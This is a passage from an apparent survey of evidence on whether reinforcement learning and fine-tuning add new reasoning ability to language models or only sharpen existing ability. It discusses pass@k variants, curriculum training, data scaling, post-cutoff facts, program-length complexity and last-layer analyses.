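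But even careful readers can miss errors. One of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is right. The method was sound, so the answer wasn't a pure guess, but a strict marker would have rejected the solution.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. It compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning, using another model to judge each solution several times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model matched the trained one given enough attempts. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model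 kept a clear lead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even at 1,024 attempts. The 2025 contest took place after the base model's training data ended, so leaked answers can't explain the lead on that contest. On MATH500, the base model solved most problems correctly within a few attempts, and on Minerva, which contains many physics questions, training brought no improvement.

Rewards in this kind of training depend only on the final answer. Wen and colleagues argue that they still favour good reasoning, as long as correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often (with probability α) than faulty reasoning does (β). If a share q of the answers contains correct reasoning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average training signal is

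(1 − q)(α − β)/σ for correct reasoning, and −q(α − β)/σ for faulty reasoning

This makes better reasoning on the training problems plausible, but doesn't guarantee it on others. The experiment's weak point is its judge, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on another reasoning model's solutions. It may accept full, orderly working more readily than the terser working of a base model. The team checked some of its verdicts by hand, and also found the same pattern whether they required one favourable verdict, a majority or all of them.

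A more basic problem with very large k, according to *Beyond Pass@k* (2025), is that pass@k approaches the share of problems the model has any nonzero chance of solving. The paper proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems a model solves with a probability of at least τ. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weights k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹. At k = 64, half the weight falls on thresholds below 1.1%. In the example with 100 problems, pass@64 doesn't change, but the share of problems solved at least 40% of the time rises from 20% to 80%. That share matters more to someone who needs a dependable model, even though the change adds no new solutions.

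### Cases where more problems became solvable

In Yue and colleagues' tests, supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions gave the opposite result to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on DeepSeek-R1's long worked solutions, outperformed its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every number of attempts. Those solutions contained approaches that the base model rarely or never produced on its own.

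Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained models in three rounds. In each round, they picked ten problems that the model solved only after many attempts and ten that it had just failed to solve in 256. They fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to those 20, then ran reinforcement learning (GRPO) on a larger set. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the starting models had left unsolved. They left 350 unsolved in total, so they also failed on 38 that the starting models could solve, whereas chance alone would produce about as many losses as gains.

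The starting scores make it hard to tell how much of this gain is new ability. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the reasoning model that Wen and colleagues trusted as their judge, solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on its first attempt and only 15.2% of MATH500. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 9.2% on MATH500, against 36.8% in Shao and colleagues' tests. Many of the starting models' answers were probably cut off or hidden. If so, training that made answers shorter or better formed would make problems look newly solvable. The published counts also disagree in places. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the pass@256 scores imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but the paper reports 86. The gain may well be real, but it would be far more convincing if it held up in a repeat test with a higher length limit.

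Agents that search for information over several rounds may have more room to learn. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gave each agent 64 attempts at every question, with up to five rounds of searching. In one category, the agent trained with reinforcement learning solved five questions that the base agent never solved, and failed one that the base agent had solved. The agent trained with supervised fine-tuning solved three new questions and failed seven that the base agent had solved. These counts are too small to be conclusive. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time, and one at least as uneven as three to seven would occur 34% of the time.

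*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect in a search agent, whose best score in two attempts exceeded its starting model's best in 16. Sharpening alone could produce this result, though *KARL* attributes it to learning beyond sharpening. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from 2% to 30% per attempt, the trained model solves it within two attempts 51% of the time, while the starting model solves it within 16 attempts only 28% of the time. The starting model would still almost certainly solve it within 256 attempts.

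The same doubt applies to *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), in which reinforcement learning on a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. *PRISM* (2026) tracked an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems where its pass rate was zero before reinforcement learning, and the rate rose steadily during training. The strength of this evidence depends on how many attempts were used to measure the initial pass rate.

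### Altered, harder and newly written problems

A gain might come from memorised answers, so the next test is whether it carries over to problems the model can't have seen. Changing the numbers in a problem makes a memorised answer wrong, but the same method still works. Changing the structure so that the familiar method fails tests whether the model understands when to use it. Harder problems require more steps or new combinations of steps, and newly written problems can't have leaked into the training data.

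The gain on the new problems should be compared with the gain on the old ones. Suppose fine-tuning raises a score from 50 to 65 on the original problems. If the score on altered problems rises from 40 to 54, nearly the whole gain carries over, and if it rises only to 42, hardly any does. With only the fine-tuned model's scores (65 and 54), we can't tell whether the second is lower because the ability doesn't fully generalise or because the altered problems are harder. This was the difficulty with Munjal and colleagues' altered problems.

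Yue and colleagues report that after 150 training steps, the model had gained 16.2 points on the training problems and 14.9 on unseen ones from the same collection, so 92% of the gain carried over. After 450 steps, the gains were 32.6 and 18.1 points, so 56% carried over. With longer training, a growing share of the gain was specific to the 2,000 training problems.

A gain that transfers to other benchmarks may not be new ability. In the same experiment, the score on MATH500, a different benchmark, rose from 34.5 to 76.3, while pass@256 slipped from 96.2 to 95.4. The gain from Yang and colleagues' ten worked solutions, a clear case of elicitation, also transferred to several benchmarks. Transfer rules out memorised answers, but a better habit of working through problems transfers as well as new knowledge does.

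The search agent in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* neither gained nor lost ability on MATH-500, which its training had not covered, but it may still have become better at searching. A gain on one benchmark supports a claim about that kind of task, and a broader claim needs tests on other kinds of tasks.

### How the gain grows with data

If a model already has an ability and only needs to learn how to show it, a few examples should be enough. If it is learning something, more examples should keep helping. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* tested this in 2024 on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models. The researchers fine-tuned them on increasing numbers of examples, from 100 up to 10,000 where the dataset allowed, in mathematics, programming, instruction following and questions that combine several facts. Accuracy P grew with the number of examples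 D roughly as

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant for each model and task. If b is 4, ten times as much data multiplies accuracy by 1.78, which takes a model from 20% to 36% and then to 63%. The next step would exceed 100%, so such a law can hold only over a limited range.

The researchers then had GPT-4o sort the mistakes of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B by type. Formatting errors had nearly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full 7,500. Choosing a model by preference would have led to the wrong choice. On GSM8K problems, GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers 84.4% of the time, although that model solved only 14.7% of the problems and the one trained on GSM8K examples solved 46.5%. Scores also rose with more training data on GSM1k, a newly written imitation of GSM8K, so leaked answers are an unlikely cause.

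The early plateau in formatting errors is good evidence that models learn an answer format quickly, but the continued rise in accuracy is weaker evidence that they learn new reasoning. Every run made three passes over its data, so larger datasets also meant more training steps. Accuracy from a single attempt can also rise through sharpening alone. Training on the 100 examples for as many steps as the full set would separate the effect of more varied data from that of longer training. Plotting pass@64 against the amount of data would show whether the models could solve a wider range of problems.

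Vergara-Browne and colleagues later found an earlier plateau when they adapted Olmo 3 32B to GSM8K in many ways, including fine-tuning on subsets of 8 to 32,768 examples. The model reached 78.4% with about 151 kilobytes of added information, and adding much more brought no substantial improvement. Olmo's pretraining data may have included more mathematics than Llama-3's, which would leave less to learn. A plateau can also occur because a teacher model's accuracy limits that of its student models, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment. A growth curve therefore describes a particular combination of model and data, and may differ for another model on the same task.

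#### Facts from after the training cutoff

Recent facts make a cleaner test of learning, because a model can't already know what happened after its pretraining data ends. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* used 100 news events from after March 2023, the cutoff for Llama-3-8B, with two questions about each. One asked for the fact directly, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The other required a further step, such as naming that artist's father. The table shows accuracy before and after fine-tuning on the events and the direct questions.

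| Starting model | Direct questions | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 8% to 65% | 12% to 37% |
| Llama-3-8B, already tuned on multi-step questions | 32% to 81% | 27% to 55% |

The direct questions were in the training data, so gains on them show only memorisation. The two-step questions were not, and gains of 25 and 28 points on them mean that both models learned new facts and could use them. The second model scored 27% to 32% before training, which suggests that it could guess some answers or had already encountered some of the events. The researchers conclude that multi-step training makes a model better at absorbing new facts. On the two-step questions, though, the second model gained barely more than the base model, and ended higher mostly because it started higher. Its advantage was clearer when the prompt supplied the relevant event: its score rose from 27% to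 71%, while the base model's rose from 12% to 34%.

### How much information the adaptation needs

Vergara-Browne and colleagues turned the superficial alignment hypothesis into a question about the length of a computer program. Let T be a task, δ a target score and θ the model's weights, which the program may read without adding to its length. The task's complexity is then

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T, given θ

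If a short program is enough, the model must already contain most of the information the task requires. Nobody can compute the shortest program in general, but any program that works gives an upper limit on its length. The team looked for short ones as follows:

1. Write a script that runs the model. Standard software libraries don't count toward its length.
2. Add something that adapts the model: a prompt with solved examples, training examples on which the script fine-tunes the model, or the weights of an adapter trained in advance.
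3. Compress any text with the model itself. A token to which the model gives probability P then takes −log₂ P bits, so a token with a probability of 0.5 takes one bit and predictable text takes almost none.
4. Measure the program's total length and its score, and keep only programs that no other program beats on both.

The models were SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B, each taken from the end of its first pretraining stage. The tasks were GSM8K, English-to-French translation, and IFEval. Translation scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

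| Model and task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, GSM8K | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo 3 7B, translation | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.4 BLEU, up from 22.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B, GSM8K | 5 × 10⁶ bits (625 kilobytes) | 67.6%, its best |
| Olmo 3 7B, IFEval | 2.5 × 10⁷ bits (3.1 megabytes) | 68.5%, its best |
| SmolLM3 3B, GSM8K | 5 × 10¹⁰ bits (6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4%, its best |

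Without adaptation, the three models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. Prompts worked best among the shortest programs, training examples among those of medium length, and stored weights among the longest. An Olmo 3 7B with random weights scored at most 1.1% on GSM8K after adaptation, so the added information helped little without pretraining. The same random model reached 26.6% on IFEval, presumably because nonsense text can still satisfy a rule such as avoiding commas.

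The gigabytes in the last row are the size of a complete set of fine-tuned weights, so they reflect how the result was stored more than what the task requires. The team estimates that the training data behind those weights compress to about 3 × 10⁷ bits, or 4 megabytes. A program that stored the data and repeated the training could therefore in principle reach the same score at less than a thousandth of the length.

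After post-training, programs longer than 10⁴ bits hardly improved the scores, and SmolLM3's best result on GSM8K rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. No program had brought the earlier version close to that, which could indicate new ability. But the whole rise can't be attributed to instruction tuning, because post-training included examples related to both GSM8K and IFEval, and SmolLM3 had also gone through another 3.2 trillion tokens of later-stage pretraining between the two versions.

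A short program also doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. Program length measures how much an adaptation adds, and even a small addition can be new. For example, a ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits, but a model that has never seen it can't produce it except by luck. The news events would likewise fit into a few kilobytes.

### Separating the superficial part

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, drew the line inside the model. They call knowledge superficial if a change to the last layer alone can reproduce it. That layer turns the model's final internal signals into token probabilities. They kept the rest of a base Llama-2 model fixed and trained an adjustment W′ to its last layer W, so that the probabilities it computed from the base model's signals h,

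softmax((W + W′)h)

matched those of the official chat version as closely as possible.

| Model | GSM8K, 7B | GSM8K, 13B | TruthfulQA, 7B | TruthfulQA, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.7% | 6.6% | 34% | 23% |
| Base with adjusted last layer | 14.0% | 22.6% | 66% | 55% |
| Chat version | 23.0% | 32.4% | 68% | 71% |

On average, the adjustment recovered 58% of the chat version's gain in mathematics and 78% of its gain on TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are true and informative. It also eliminated toxic and unsafe answers in the team's tests, as the chat version did. Most of what it couldn't reproduce was reasoning and the use of earlier context. In one problem, the adjusted model set out the right steps but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894, while the chat version correctly got 694.

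The remaining 42% in mathematics isn't necessarily new ability, because fine-tuning may bring out an existing skill through earlier layers. Adjusting the last layer can also be a large change, since that layer has about 131 million weights in Llama-2-7B. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried the method on Olmo 3 7B, it produced neither short programs nor high scores. Chen and colleagues classify part of the gain on GSM8K as deep, whereas a 545-byte program was enough to bring Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on the same benchmark. These results involve different models and definitions, and a short prompt can trigger a lot of computation in a network's middle layers.

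Du and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal signals into separate features, to track how Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct changed during reinforcement learning. The features that grew stronger were mostly active at paragraph breaks, the starts of new steps, mathematical symbols and the marks around an answer. They then added those features to the starting model's signals without further training. This raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required form from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after reinforcement learning. Accuracy regardless of form changed much less.

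Training for another 2,000 steps then raised accuracy, regardless of answer format, from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the team calls a genuine gain in reasoning. All these percentages are consistent with a test of 120 questions, on which the rise would be 13 questions, or about 1.8 standard errors if the two scores were independent. Even if the gain is real, it was measured with one answer per question, so the model may again have only become more likely to give correct answers it could already produce.

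### Reading the results

The table gives the likeliest reading of each outcome and the main way it can mislead.

| Outcome | Likeliest reading | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 rises; the problems solved in many attempts stay the same | Sharper sampling of existing ability | Lucky guesses may inflate the starting model's total |
| pass@1 rises; fewer problems are solvable in many attempts | Sharpening that has lost rare solutions, perhaps through overfitting | Too few attempts to find the fine-tuned model's rare solutions |
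| The model solves problems that the starting model fails in hundreds of attempts | New ability | A poor prompt or length limit may have held the starting model back |
| The gain disappears on altered or newly written problems | Memorised answers or a narrow skill | The new problems may be too hard for either model |
| The gain carries over to such problems | Something more general than memorised answers | Better form and working habits carry over too |
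| The gain levels off after a few hundred examples | Elicitation or answer format | The teacher or the benchmark may have reached its limit |
| The gain keeps growing with more data | Learning | More data usually means more training steps, and sharpening can be slow |
| A very short program reaches the score | The model already held most of the information | A new fact can also fit into a few bits |
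| Only long programs reach the score | Possibly learning | A shorter program may exist |
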